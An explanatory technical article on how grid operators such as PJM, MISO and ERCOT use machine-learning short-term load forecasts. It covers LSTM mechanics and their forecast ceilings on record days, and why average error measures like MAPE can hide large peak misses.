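# Machine-learning short-term load forecasting for power grids: how accuracy is tested and what reliability requires

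## How grid operators use short-term demand forecasts

Short-term load forecasting means predicting electricity demand from a few minutes to about a week ahead. Load is the electric power that customers draw from the grid at a given moment, measured in megawatts (MW). The main users of these forecasts are grid operators, which balance supply and demand across a region. Many power plants need hours to start, and some need more than a day, so operators have to choose which ones to run before they know how much power customers will use.

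The U.S. grid operators PJM, MISO, ISO New England and ERCOT all use machine learning somewhere in their forecasting. PJM runs the grid in a region from New Jersey to Illinois, MISO serves 15 states in the middle of the country and Manitoba, Canada, ISO New England serves the six New England states, and ERCOT manages about 90% of the load in Texas. Researchers keep proposing newer models, most often recurrent neural networks, and often report average errors below 2%. How useful that accuracy is to an operator depends on when in the day the forecast arrives and what the operator can still change.

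### Why supply has to match load

A power grid's wires store almost no energy, so generators must produce nearly all electricity at the moment customers use it. Batteries and pumped-storage reservoirs relax this constraint slightly, but the operator has to schedule them too. Most large generators are heavy spinning machines that turn in step with one another, and their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, nominally 60 cycles per second in North America. When load exceeds generation, the shortfall is drawn from the machines' rotational energy, so they slow down and the frequency falls. Excess generation speeds them up and raises the frequency.

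A surplus of power can arise as abruptly as a shortage. EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* describes an event in which large computing loads disconnected from the grid, frequency and voltage rose, and operators had to restore normal conditions.

Small departures from 60 cycles per second happen all the time, and automatic controls correct them. Large ones are dangerous because generators disconnect to avoid damage when the frequency strays too far, and each disconnection can deepen the imbalance. *System Operations Report* (Smith and Kimmel, 2026), a monthly account of PJM's performance, lists what the North American Electric Reliability Corporation's (NERC) frequency rules are meant to prevent, including unplanned loss of load or generation and cascading outages. The rules are based on area control error, which combines the departure of frequency from its target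 with the gap between a region's planned and actual exchanges with its neighbors. NERC does not allow an operator to exceed its limit on this error for more than 30 consecutive minutes. PJM aims to stay within the limit for 99% of all minutes, and it beat that goal in every month of 2024 and 2025.

The load forecast largely determines which plants are running when a forecast error or plant failure occurs. Automatic controls and reserve hold the frequency steady. Reserve is the generating capacity or controllable demand that an operator keeps ready for these events. In January 2026, PJM called on its fastest reserve four times, for between four and a half and just over nine minutes each time.

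### One operating day at PJM

Grid operators schedule the slowest-starting plants first. PJM's energy market manual (2025) requires plants that need more than 24 hours to start to submit binding offers for the next seven days, since PJM may have to call on them before that day's ordinary market opens. PJM's *Resource Scheduling Prior to the Day Ahead Energy Market Phase 2* (2026) outlines a process in which PJM would issue an alert three to seven days in advance, then select plants using software that takes in its own load forecast and assumptions about trade with neighboring regions. Under a companion proposal, PJM's *Resource Scheduling Prior to the Day Ahead Energy Market Phase 1* (2026), offers from plants that need more than 24 hours to start would become binding when PJM decides to schedule them, and offers from quicker plants would become binding when the day-ahead market closes.

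That market takes place on the morning before the operating day. *Short-Term Load Forecasting* (Anastasio, 2020) says PJM posted its day-ahead forecast at 10:15, and bidding closes at 11:00. Plant owners offer generation, and the companies that supply customers bid for the power they expect to need in each hour. PJM's software then finds the cheapest set of plants that covers the bids and the reserve requirement without overloading transmission lines. Choosing which plants will be on in each hour is called unit commitment, while deciding how much each running plant produces is called dispatch. PJM publishes the results before 13:30, and they are financially binding on buyers and sellers.

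PJM's day-ahead market clears on the load that buyers bid for, not on PJM's own forecast, according to its training material (PJM, 2023). The market uses the forecast only to cap those bids. PJM multiplies its forecast of peak load in a zone by each supplier's recent share of that zone's load, and caps the supplier's bids at 1.3 times the result or the result plus 10 MW, whichever is larger. A supplier with a tenth of the load in a zone with a forecast peak of 10,000 MW could therefore bid for at most 1,300 MW. The cap prevents large overbids but does nothing about buyers who bid for too little.

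After the morning market, plant owners may revise their offers until 14:15, when PJM carries out its Reliability Assessment and Commitment run. The run uses PJM's updated load forecast, the revised offers and the latest plant availability. If the plants from the morning market cannot cover the forecast, PJM commits more, choosing those that cost least to start and keep running. An under-forecast (a forecast below the load that occurs) at this point can leave out a plant that will be needed the next day but cannot be started in time.

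PJM can repeat its reliability run through the evening and the operating day as forecasts change. It times these repeats around the three intraday deadlines for ordering gas, because even a gas plant that could start within hours needs fuel. PJM also measures the error of its day-ahead peak forecast using the 18:00 version. That version comes seven hours after bidding closes and nearly four hours after the main reliability run, so the published error is for a forecast that used newer weather information than the one used to make most of the commitments.

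PJM has fewer options on the day itself. In the last hour or so, it can still start fast-start resources, which it defines as those that need no more than an hour from notice to operation. By default, these include combustion turbines, diesel engines, hydroelectric plants and batteries. PJM can also decide not to call on a combustion turbine it scheduled the day before, though the owner may receive a credit, and it can release a plant whose owner asks not to run if reliability does not depend on it. Scheduling too much generation is therefore easier to correct than scheduling too little, though the correction has a cost.

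Every five minutes, PJM's dispatch software sets the plants' output to minimize total cost. A running plant can change its output only as fast as its ramp rate allows and only up to its maximum. The software uses a five-minute load forecast, which PJM makes by joining the most recent load measurements to the hourly forecast with a smooth curve (a cubic spline). Any error in the hourly forecast therefore carries over into the five-minute forecast, except in the first few intervals, which depend mostly on the measurements.

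If too little capacity is left at this stage, PJM runs short of reserves before it runs short of power. Smith and Kimmel count 19 approved shortage cases in January 2026, each covering a single dispatch interval. Some occurred at the evening peak, and four occurred in the early morning of January 24, when load was rising and PJM was exporting power to its neighbors. Eleven were related to transmission problems on one evening, so the count doesn't measure forecast quality.

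In a June presentation to Indiana regulators, MISO (2024) divided the same work by lead time instead of time of day. Its forward process commits plants more than 16 hours ahead, an intra-day process covers 4 to 16 hours ahead, and a look-ahead process handles the last three hours before the five-minute market. The intra-day process can still commit a plant that needs ten hours to start, but only if it does so at least ten hours ahead. The look-ahead process cannot start that plant in time, no matter how accurate the forecast has become.

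### What drives load

Hour of the day, weekday and season give load its regular shape. Weather, especially temperature, accounts for much of the difference between one Tuesday and the next. PJM plotted its load against temperature for weekday daytime hours from July 2021 to July 2022. Load changed by about 400 MW per degree Fahrenheit where it was least sensitive to temperature, and by about 2,600 MW per degree on hot days. MISO estimates that its own load changes by up to 2,000 MW per degree. If PJM's load on a hot afternoon is 140,000 MW, 2,600 MW is nearly 2%. Even with a perfect load model, a one-degree error in the weather forecast can therefore produce a load forecast error as large as the average errors that papers report.

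Operators put a good deal of effort into weather data. PJM buys weather forecasts from three vendors, averages them with weights based on their recent performance, and forecasts load separately in 10 zones. MISO's models use temperature, humidity, wind speed, cloud cover, minutes of sunshine and rain.

Holidays are harder to forecast because each one comes only once a year and people do not return to their routines all at once. PJM's hourly error averaged 1.73% in January 2026, but its errors at the peak hour were larger on some days with unexpected weather or a recent holiday. On January 12, colder weather than expected led PJM to under-forecast the peak by 3.56%. On January 20, the day after a federal holiday, the forecast peak was 4.07% too high even though the day was cold. A week later, temperatures were much warmer than expected across the region, and PJM over-forecast the peak by 7.65%.

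Rooftop solar adds a complication of a different sort. Panels on homes and businesses sit on the customer's side of the meter, so the operator does not see their output directly. It sees only that customers draw less from the grid. In ISO-NE's *CELT 2026 Methodology*, which covers the long-term forecast for New England, gross load equals net load plus the output of these behind-the-meter panels. Gross load is what customers consume, and net load is what the grid has to deliver. (Operators also use "net load" for what remains after subtracting wind and solar farms on the grid itself, so the meaning depends on the document.)

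Suppose customers in a region consume 30,000 MW at noon and their rooftop solar panels produce 4,000 MW, so the grid supplies 26,000 MW. If clouds then halve the solar output, the load on the grid rises by 2,000 MW even though customers are using no more electricity. Rooftop solar also changes load over years. In PJM's records for the Mid-Atlantic, midday load in April fell from 2016 to 2023 as owners added panels. A model trained on the April 2016 pattern would now forecast too much load at noon. PJM therefore collects new estimates of rooftop solar output every hour and uses a forecast of that output as an input to its load forecast.

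### What operators run today

For over 20 years, ISO New England has relied on neural networks to forecast demand up to seven days ahead, according to Zheng (2025) in *AI in Grid Operations and Planning*. A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes until the formula reproduces past data well. Zheng calls load forecasting the most successful use of machine learning in grid operations. ISO New England's goal for its short-term forecast error is 1.8% from October to May and 2.6% from June to August. The looser summer goal would make sense if demand is most sensitive to temperature on hot days.

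PJM blends several forecasting methods. Its 2023 material names eight models, four of them neural networks. Of the neural networks, one uses temperature, one uses an index that also reflects humidity, and two are suited to sudden changes in weather. Two other models search the records for past days with similar weather, and the last two are weighted averages of other forecasts. Dispatchers can adjust the output by hand. Once a day, PJM also runs a backcast, feeding the models the weather that actually occurred. Any remaining error did not come from the weather forecast, so the backcast helps distinguish a poor model from poor inputs.

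MISO combines neural networks with linear regression, a simpler method that forecasts load as a weighted sum of its inputs. According to its June 2024 presentation, neural networks help with forecasts from one week to five minutes ahead. Later that year, in a briefing for Wisconsin legislators, MISO (2024) listed several efforts to improve load and renewable forecasting, including combinations of several models and a load forecasting model from Stanford.

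Since then MISO has also applied machine learning to the uncertainty around the forecast. By fall 2025 a machine-learning model was setting part of its reserve requirement, according to MISO slides in Public Interest Organizations' *Motion to Intervene and Request for Rehearing and Stay*. The slides report that MISO's risk predictions that season were 92% accurate overall but 0% accurate on the six high-risk days. The season has 91 days, so a rule that never predicted high risk would have been right on about 93% of them. MISO's *Operationalizing Uncertainty* gives hourly ratings, with the late afternoon of March 16, 2026 rated high risk, the following hour medium and the rest of the evening low.

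The forecasting tools described in ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) predict how much charge batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will use. They do not predict total load, for which ERCOT publishes a Mid-Term Load Forecast. Each tool averages the results of seven kinds of model. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), the recurrent network used most in load-forecasting papers, supplies an additional forecast in some extreme weather. ERCOT says machine learning has been adopted slowly partly because it is hard to explain what the models do, and it describes much of its own data as incomplete, inconsistent and hard to access. Operators elsewhere seem to be at a similar stage. Most of the six operators from Australia, Europe and the United States that met in September 2024 were still exploring machine learning for operational forecasting, according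 to AEMO's *AI in Power Systems*.

The forecasts of PJM and MISO have much the same reach, and ERCOT has chosen similar horizons for its battery and flexible-load tools.

| Operator and forecast | Time step | How far ahead | New forecast every |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM, hourly load | 1 hour | 7 days | hour |
| PJM, five-minute load | 5 minutes | 6 hours | 5 minutes |
| MISO, medium-term load | 1 hour | 7 days | 15 minutes |
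| MISO, short-term load | 5 minutes | 6 hours | 5 minutes |
| ERCOT, batteries and flexible load | 5 minutes | 2 hours | hour |
| ERCOT, batteries and flexible load | 1 hour | 24 hours and 7 days | hour |

The machine-learning forecasts come from models that were first trained on past records. Texas RE (2026), the body that oversees grid reliability in the ERCOT region, separates this training phase from real-time use, in which new data arrive, the model makes a prediction and an operator reviews it before anyone acts. Training data are the past loads, weather readings and calendar entries used to tune the model. Developers keep other records, called test data, out of the tuning and use them afterwards to measure the model's forecast errors.

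## How recurrent neural networks forecast demand

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. In load forecasting a step is usually an hour. The network begins with the oldest hour in a window of recent records, updates its state for each hour that follows, and converts the final state into a forecast. An LSTM is a recurrent network with extra controls over how much of the state changes at each step.

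### The input vector

For every hour in the window, the LSTM receives an input vector, a list of numbers describing that hour. Gasparin, Lukovic and Alippi (2019), in *Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, trained LSTMs and several other networks to forecast the next day's load in New England. In the fullest version of their test, each vector held the load, temperatures from 25 weather stations, and the hour, day, month and year. The window covered four days, so the LSTM processed 96 vectors before producing a forecast.

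Calendar inputs such as the hour need careful encoding because, as plain numbers, hours 23 and 0 are as far apart as two hours can be, although they are adjacent. Gasparin and colleagues encoded the hour as a list of 24 numbers, with a 1 in the current hour's position and 0 everywhere else. Another common method represents the hour as a point on a circle, using a sine and a cosine.

Developers also rescale the inputs, because loads run to tens of thousands of megawatts and temperatures only to tens of degrees. Yin Zheng (2026), in *Performance Assessment of LSTM Networks for Short-Term Load Forecasting*, a study of hourly load from part of PJM, put every input on a scale from 0 to 1:

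scaled load = (load − lowest load) / (highest load − lowest load)

If loads in the training data run from 10,000 to 30,000 MW, scaling them to between 0 and 1 turns a load of 25,000 MW into 0.75. The lowest and highest values have to come from the training data alone, or information about the test period would leak into the model. A later record of 32,000 MW would therefore become 1.1, which is higher than any value in the training data.

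### One hour's update

An LSTM consists of units, and each unit stores two numbers. Its cell state, c, is a running memory. Its hidden state, h, is the part of that memory that the unit passes on. The New England LSTMs had between 15 and 50 units in each layer. At every hour the network calculates three gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1, and a candidate value that it may add to the memory. Apart from the choice of letters, these are the equations in Bianchi, Maiorino and colleagues (2017), *An overview and comparative analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks*:

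| Quantity | Equation |
|---|---|
| Forget gate | fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + R_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f) |
| Input gate | iₜ = σ(W_i xₜ + R_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i) |
| Output gate | oₜ = σ(W_o xₜ + R_o hₜ₋₁ + b_o) |
| Candidate | gₜ = tanh(W_g xₜ + R_g hₜ₋₁ + b_g) |
| New cell state | cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ |
| New hidden state | hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ) |

Here xₜ is the input vector for hour t, and hₜ₋₁ is the hidden state from the hour before. W and R are matrices of weights, and b is a vector of constants. Training sets the values of all three. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. The symbol ⊙ means that two vectors are multiplied entry by entry, with one entry for each unit. The forget gate controls how much of the old memory is kept, the input gate controls how much of the candidate is added, and the output gate controls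 how much of the result appears in the hidden state.

Take a single unit at 17:00 whose cell state from 16:00 is 0.5. Suppose the weighted sum inside its forget gate comes to 2.2, which the sigmoid turns into about 0.9. Suppose also that the input gate is 0.4, the candidate 0.8 and the output gate 0.7. Then:

cₜ = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.45 + 0.32 = 0.77

hₜ = 0.7 × tanh(0.77) ≈ 0.7 × 0.647 ≈ 0.45

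The forget gate determines how long such a value lasts. If the gate stays at 0.9 for another 24 hours and nothing new enters, only 8% of the 0.77 is left, compared with 79% if the gate stays at 0.99. A unit can therefore carry information about yesterday's heat into today's forecast only if its forget gate stays close to 1. The gate never reaches exactly 1 because, as Bianchi and colleagues note, a sigmoid does so only for an infinitely large input.

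After the last hour in the window, a readout converts the hidden state into loads. The simplest is a linear readout, which multiplies each hidden value by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. For a day-ahead forecast, it has 24 sets of weights, one for each hour of the next day. If the unit above has a weight of 0.6 for 18:00, its hidden value of 0.45 adds 0.27 to the scaled forecast for that hour, or 5,400 MW with a training range of 20,000 MW.

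### Training the weights

The weights start as random numbers, so the first forecasts are useless. Training reduces a loss function, which measures how far the forecasts are from the loads that occurred. Most load-forecasting networks use the mean squared error:

L = (1/N) Σ (actual load − forecast load)²

The loss squares each forecast error, so a 2,000 MW error counts four times as much as a 1,000 MW error. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, which discourages the network from fitting chance patterns in the training data.

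The computer then works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this for each small batch of examples, usually making many passes through the data. Most developers use a version called Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. In *Forecasting Energy Consumption using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Maity and Tukarul (2025) set aside 15% of their records as validation data and stopped training once the error on those records had not improved for 10 passes.

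Training a recurrent network involves calculating backward through every hour in the window. Older, simple recurrent networks replace their whole state at each step, and the signal that adjusts the weights for an early hour is a product of one factor per step. If each factor is 0.9, the signal shrinks to about 0.00000002 of its original size over a week of hourly steps, so the network learns almost nothing from the start of the window. In an LSTM, the main factor along the cell state is the forget gate, which training can push toward 1 so that the signal shrinks less.

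Squared error also affects the shape of the forecast, because the forecast that minimizes it is the average of the possible outcomes given the inputs. If a peak could come at either 17:00 or 19:00, a low, broad hump scores better than a sharp peak at the wrong hour. When Gasparin and colleagues forecast the load of a single house near Paris, their best network followed the general curve but missed the steep peaks. They suggested that squared error might be the reason, but said some of the peaks may have been unpredictable. A region's load is much smoother than a household's, so the effect should be weaker in regional forecasts.

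### Forecasting many hours ahead

Forecasting the next hour is easier than forecasting tomorrow, because load rarely changes much in an hour. Yin Zheng's LSTM used the previous 168 hours to predict the next hour's load. Its mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average error as a percentage of actual load, was 0.72% on the test data. Its largest error was 2,962 MW, about 13 times the average error. Neither figure measures how well the network would predict tomorrow's 18:00 load at 10:00 today, when PJM's day-ahead market needs a forecast.

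A model that predicts load one hour ahead can forecast a full day if it is run repeatedly. It predicts the first hour, uses that prediction in place of a measured load to predict the second, and continues to the 24th. This recursive method needs only one model, but an error in the first hour becomes part of the input for every later hour. The direct method avoids this by training 24 models, one for each hour ahead. A single model with 24 outputs can also predict the whole day at once. *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* (2011) also covers two combinations of these methods, one of which divides the day into blocks and trains a model for each.

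Gasparin and colleagues compared the recursive and all-at-once methods on New England's load. They reported root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared forecast error, as a percentage of the range of loads in the training data.

| Inputs to the LSTM | All 24 hours at once | Hour by hour |
|---|---|---|
| Past load only | 6.47% | 8.52% |
| Past load, temperature and calendar | 6.01% | 4.59% |

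With past load as the only input, the recursive method did worse than the all-at-once method, apparently because its errors accumulated. It did better once temperature and calendar variables were added. The researchers think the recursive networks made better use of the temperatures, but those networks may also have had more recent temperatures. Each time the procedure feeds back a predicted load, it attaches the other variables for that hour, so the recursive LSTM appears to have received temperatures measured during the day it was forecasting. The all-at-once LSTM had temperatures only up to the start of that day. An operator would have to use forecast temperatures for the day ahead, which could remove part of the recursive method's advantage.

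Encoder-decoder networks are a variation on the recursive method. One recurrent network compresses the window into a list of numbers, and a second uses that list to forecast load hour by hour. During training, developers can give the second network either the true load from the previous hour or its own prediction of that load. A network trained on true loads must still forecast from its own predictions, because tomorrow's loads are not yet known, and it has not been trained on inputs that contain its own errors. In the test with past load only, training on predictions cut the error from 7.13% to 5.67%. With temperature and calendar inputs, however, training on true loads gave the lower error, 4.74% against 5.28%.

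### Why record days are difficult

An LSTM with a linear readout has a highest possible forecast, and no input can raise it. The output gate lies between 0 and 1 and tanh(c) between −1 and 1, so their product, the hidden value, also lies between −1 and 1. *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024), a study of what recurrent networks can learn to count, makes the same observation and adds that the cell state itself has no such bound. The readout multiplies the hidden values by weights that no longer change after training. If v₁ to vₙ are those weights and b is the constant, then:

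highest possible forecast = b + |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

Suppose a network has three units with readout weights of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.4, and a constant of 0.1. Its scaled forecast cannot exceed 1.3 at any temperature. On the scale above, where 0 means 10,000 MW and 1 means 30,000 MW, that limit is 36,000 MW. Adding a layer between the LSTM and the output, as in Yin Zheng's network, changes the formula but does not remove the limit, because the layer's inputs are still bounded.

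In this example the ceiling is well above the highest load in the training data, so the network could forecast a modest new record. But its response weakens long before the forecast reaches the ceiling, so another degree may add less to the forecast on a hotter day. When a cell state rises from 0 to 1, its tanh rises by 0.76, compared with only 0.03 when the state rises from 2 to 3.

Some of the best evidence on this ceiling comes from hydrology, where researchers use LSTMs to predict river flow from rainfall. *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks* (Baste, Klotz and colleagues, 2025) describes five LSTMs with 64 units each, trained on 196 Swiss river basins. The ceiling calculated from their readout weights averaged 73 mm of runoff per day, although the training data included a flood of 183 mm. Flows above the ceiling made up about 0.01% of the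 training data, so underpredicting them added little to the average loss. The researchers then replaced the rainfall on wet days with rarer storms, up to those expected once in 300 years. The highest prediction was 60 mm, and it did not rise even when they entered an impossible 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days.

Saturated cell states were only part of the reason. In one-day storms, many units were not saturated, but their input gates had closed, which kept most of the extra rainfall input from reaching the cell state. The gate is a sigmoid of a weighted sum, so if rainfall has a negative weight in that sum, an extreme value pushes the gate toward 0.

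River floods can be many times larger than ordinary flows, while a record load usually exceeds a normal annual peak by a much smaller margin. A load model is therefore less likely than a flood model to have a ceiling below values that have already occurred. The more realistic danger is that its forecasts flatten as they approach the ceiling. At PJM's hot-day rate of about 2,600 MW per degree Fahrenheit, a heat wave five degrees hotter than any in the training data would add another 13,000 MW of load. A network whose units are nearly saturated would predict a smaller increase and under-forecast the peak.

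Maity and Tukarul saw errors of this sort in their LSTM. Its error averaged 2.42% but occasionally spiked in extreme weather, and it sometimes predicted too little demand during sharp rises. They attributed the weather errors to the small number of such events in the training data. Saturation could produce the same pattern, and their test does not distinguish between the two explanations.

### Trees and straight lines

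Tree ensembles, the main alternative to neural networks in many forecasting studies, have a stricter limit on how high a load they can forecast. A decision tree groups hours using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the temperature is above 90 degrees, and forecasts the average load of the training hours in the same group. A random forest averages the forecasts of many such trees. An average of past loads cannot exceed the highest past load, so a random forest trained on loads up to 30,000 MW cannot forecast a higher load.

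Gradient boosting builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The summed corrections can slightly exceed the highest load in the training data. But the forecast stops changing with temperature above the highest temperature split in the trees, so a day at 110 degrees gets the same forecast as one at 100 if no tree separates them.

A linear regression with a temperature weight of 2,600 MW per degree adds 2,600 MW to its forecast for every further degree, with no upper limit. Actual load could rise more slowly once every air conditioner is already running, or faster in a deep freeze if heat pumps switch on their electric backup heaters. PJM's load is also far less sensitive to temperature in mild weather than on hot days, so a slope fitted to one range of temperatures can be badly wrong in another. But a regression's forecast keeps moving in the right direction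 on a record day, which may be a reason to run one alongside neural networks, as MISO does.

### Designs that relax the limit

The most direct remedy is to connect the inputs directly to the output. In echo state networks, another type of recurrent network that Bianchi and colleagues tested on load, the readout can add a weighted sum of the inputs to the weighted sum of the hidden values. If temperature is one of those inputs, the forecast keeps changing with it even when every hidden value is at its limit. Like a linear regression, the network then extrapolates beyond its training data at a constant rate, which may be wrong there.

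Another approach lets the ceiling move with recent load. Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, rescaled each input window by its own average and standard deviation, then reversed the scaling on the forecast. In an LSTM, this would replace a fixed ceiling in megawatts with one set a fixed number of standard deviations above the window's average. If that number were 3, a week with an average of 22,000 MW and a standard deviation of 3,000 MW would allow forecasts up to 31,000 MW. A hotter week with an average of 25,000 MW and a standard deviation of 3,500 MW would allow forecasts up to 35,500 MW. This helps when a heat wave builds over several days. It helps less when a cold front follows a mild week, because the window still reflects the mild weather.

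Larger networks and more varied training data raised the ceiling on predictions in the river tests, but predictions still fell well short of the highest flow. Increasing the network from 64 to 256 units raised the theoretical ceiling from 73 to 120 mm and the highest prediction from 60 to 75 mm. Adding 531 American basins to the training data raised the highest prediction to 110 mm, but the highest flow in the combined data was 299 mm. Baste and colleagues also tried other loss functions, which reduced the problem but did not solve it.

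Their hybrid model, in which an LSTM sets the parameters of a conventional water-balance model, did better on extremes. The water-balance model then calculates the flow. In the three basins with the strongest response, rainfall in a 300-year storm was 39% higher than in a 50-year storm. The hybrid's predicted flow rose by 51% and the plain LSTM's by 6%. The plain LSTM was slightly more accurate on ordinary test data, so anyone choosing by average accuracy would have picked the model that failed in the largest storms. A comparable hybrid for load forecasting might use an LSTM to adjust the coefficients of a regression on temperature.

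xLSTM, a recent redesign of the LSTM, includes a version that replaces the sigmoid in the input gate with an exponential function, which has no upper limit. Because unlimited values make training unstable, the design includes a stabilizing step, but Baste and colleagues point out that this step brings back a form of saturation.

### From the 1990s to pretrained models

In the 1990s, researchers were training feedforward neural networks to forecast load. These networks take in the whole input window at once and carry no state from hour to hour. One early design described by Gasparin and colleagues had a single hidden layer and produced a 24-hour forecast from load and temperature. Another study from that decade found that a network that fed back its own predictions was more accurate and quicker to train than one with 24 outputs. The neural networks that ISO New England has run for more than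 20 years date from this period or soon after.

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM in 1997, but load forecasters took it up much later. In 2017, Bianchi and colleagues wrote that few studies had used LSTMs to predict real-valued series of any kind. They knew of no load-forecasting study that used the standard gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative that merges the LSTM's forget and input gates. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Short-Term Electricity-Load Forecasting by Deep Learning*, found 650 papers on the subject from 2014 to 2023. Fewer than 10 a year appeared up to 2016, and more than 100 a year by 2021.

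The gates may not explain the better forecasts. On New England's load, Gasparin and colleagues found that simple recurrent networks did about as well as LSTMs and GRUs. The gated networks were clearly better only on the irregular load of a single house. A region's load repeats so regularly that a network may not need a long memory to predict it on most days.

Many newer models are transformers, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer compares parts of the window directly with one another and calculates how much weight to give each, a process called attention. Unlike a recurrent network, it carries no state from hour to hour. Informer, a transformer for long series, saves computation by making only some of these comparisons. PatchTST first cuts the series into patches, which were 12 hours long in the benchmark by Kaljevic and colleagues. The same benchmark included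 TimesNet, which is not a transformer. It finds the strongest cycles in the window, such as daily and weekly ones, and arranges the data in a grid to compare the same point in successive cycles.

Developers of pretrained time-series models train them on large collections of series from many fields, so that users can forecast a new series without training anything. TimesFM 2.5, Chronos-2 and Moirai 2.0 are transformers, while TiRex uses xLSTM. These four models have between 11 million and 200 million parameters, while Yin Zheng's LSTM has about 120,000, judging by its layer sizes. Users can also fine-tune a pretrained model by continuing its training on local data.

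Of these four, only Chronos-2 accepts a forecast of tomorrow's weather. The other three use only past load, so they cannot respond to an approaching cold front until load begins to change. On data from one North American utility, a fine-tuned Chronos-2 had a MAPE of 2.69% without the next day's temperatures and 1.99% with perfect knowledge of them. Adding random errors to those temperatures, about as large as those of a simple statistical temperature forecast, raised the MAPE to 2.58%, erasing most of the gain.

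Results for pretrained models without fine-tuning vary widely. In Kaljevic and colleagues' tests, the models' errors on day-ahead load were between about 2.7% and 4%. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) reports errors from 7.7% to over 14% and describes them as far too high for grid operation. The two ranges are not directly comparable, because the second also covers solar and wind power and the study scaled its errors differently. Earlier studies summarized in *FETS Benchmark* (2026) also had mixed results. Pretrained models matched transformers trained from scratch when forecasting household load, but task-specific models were consistently more accurate than pretrained ones on European electricity prices.

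## What average error measures show and leave out

A forecast error is the forecast minus the load that occurred, so over-forecasts have positive errors and under-forecasts negative ones. A year of hourly forecasts produces 8,760 errors, which researchers and operators usually summarize with one or two averages. The most common, mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), does not show whether the forecasts were too high or too low, or whether most of the error came from a few bad days.

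### Seven measures

In these formulas, yₜ is the actual load in hour t, fₜ is the forecast, eₜ = fₜ − yₜ is the error, and n is the number of hours. "Abs" means the size of a number without its sign.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | (1/n) Σ eₜ | Are the forecasts too high or too low on average? |
| Mean absolute error (MAE) | (1/n) Σ abs(eₜ) | How many megawatts is the forecast off by on average? |
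| Root mean square error (RMSE) | √[(1/n) Σ eₜ²] | How large are the errors if big ones count extra? |
| MAPE | (100/n) Σ abs(eₜ)/yₜ | How large is the average error relative to load? |
| Error at the daily peak | 100 × eₚ/yₚ, where p is the hour of highest load | How far off was the forecast when load was highest? |
| Largest miss | highest abs(eₜ) | How bad was the worst hour? |
| Skill score | 1 − RMSE / RMSE of the baseline | How much better is the model than a simple or existing forecast? |

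Suppose load in three successive hours is 100,000, 120,000 and 110,000 MW, and the forecasts are 102,000, 117,000 and 111,000 MW. The errors are +2,000, −3,000 and +1,000 MW. The MAE is 2,000 MW, the RMSE about 2,160 MW and the MAPE 1.8%. The bias is zero, although the largest error is at the peak, where the forecast is 2.5% too low. If a baseline had an RMSE of 3,600 MW for the same hours, the skill score would be 40%.

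PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) measures the error at the peak by comparing each day's highest load with the forecast for that same hour. Another method compares the highest load with the highest forecast, whatever the hour. If a forecast has the right peak of 130,000 MW but puts it an hour early, the second method gives an error of zero, even if the forecast for the real peak hour was 4,000 MW too low.

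A forecast described as "98% accurate" usually has a MAPE of 2%, because accuracy in this sense is 100 minus MAPE, not the percentage of the time the forecast was right. MISO's 92% accuracy for its risk predictions, however, was the percentage of predictions that were right. On a load of 130,000 MW, a 98% accurate forecast has an average error of 2,600 MW, more than the output of two large nuclear reactors.

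### Two forecasts with the same MAPE

Consider two forecasts of the daily peak over 100 winter days. Forecast A misses every peak by 2%. Forecast B misses 95 peaks by 1.5% and the other five by 11.5%.

MAPE of A = 2.0%

MAPE of B = (95 × 1.5% + 5 × 11.5%) / 100 = 2.0%

RMSE of A = 2.0%

RMSE of B = √[(95 × 1.5² + 5 × 11.5²) / 100] = √8.75 ≈ 3.0%

If each peak is 130,000 MW, A's worst miss is 2,600 MW and B's is 14,950 MW. With 4,000 MW of reserve for forecast errors, an operator could cover every under-forecast by A, but none of B's five large misses if they were under-forecasts. Yet B is closer than A on 95 days out of 100, so anyone who tried both for an ordinary week would probably prefer B.

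RMSE does distinguish the two forecasts, because the five bad days account for about three-quarters of B's squared error. But B's RMSE is only 1.5 times A's, while B's worst miss is almost six times A's. A forecast that missed every peak by 3% would have about the same RMSE as B, but its worst miss would be only 3,900 MW.

PJM's forecasts for January 2026 show a milder case of the same pattern. Smith and Kimmel give an average peak error of 1.87% for the month, but the forecast missed by more than 3% on four days, including January 28, when it was 5.41% too high. If the monthly figure is a simple average of the daily errors, those four days account for over a third of the month's total error, and the other 27 days averaged about 1.4%.

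Averages over all hours include many nights and mild afternoons, when load is easier to predict. Smith and Kimmel report that PJM's error in June 2026 averaged 1.63% over all hours and 2.09% at the peak. Some researchers also measure error separately for extreme weather. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids*, a 2026 study, calculates each of its error measures for the whole test set, for heat waves alone and for cold snaps alone.

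### Forecasts that are too high or too low

Suppose load is 100,000 MW at each of ten daily peaks. One forecast is 3,000 MW too high every time, and another is 3,000 MW too low. Both have an MAE, an RMSE and a largest miss of 3,000 MW, and a MAPE of 3%. Only the bias differs, at +3,000 MW for the first and −3,000 MW for the second. An operator would much rather have the high forecast, because the low one could leave it short of plants that take hours to start.

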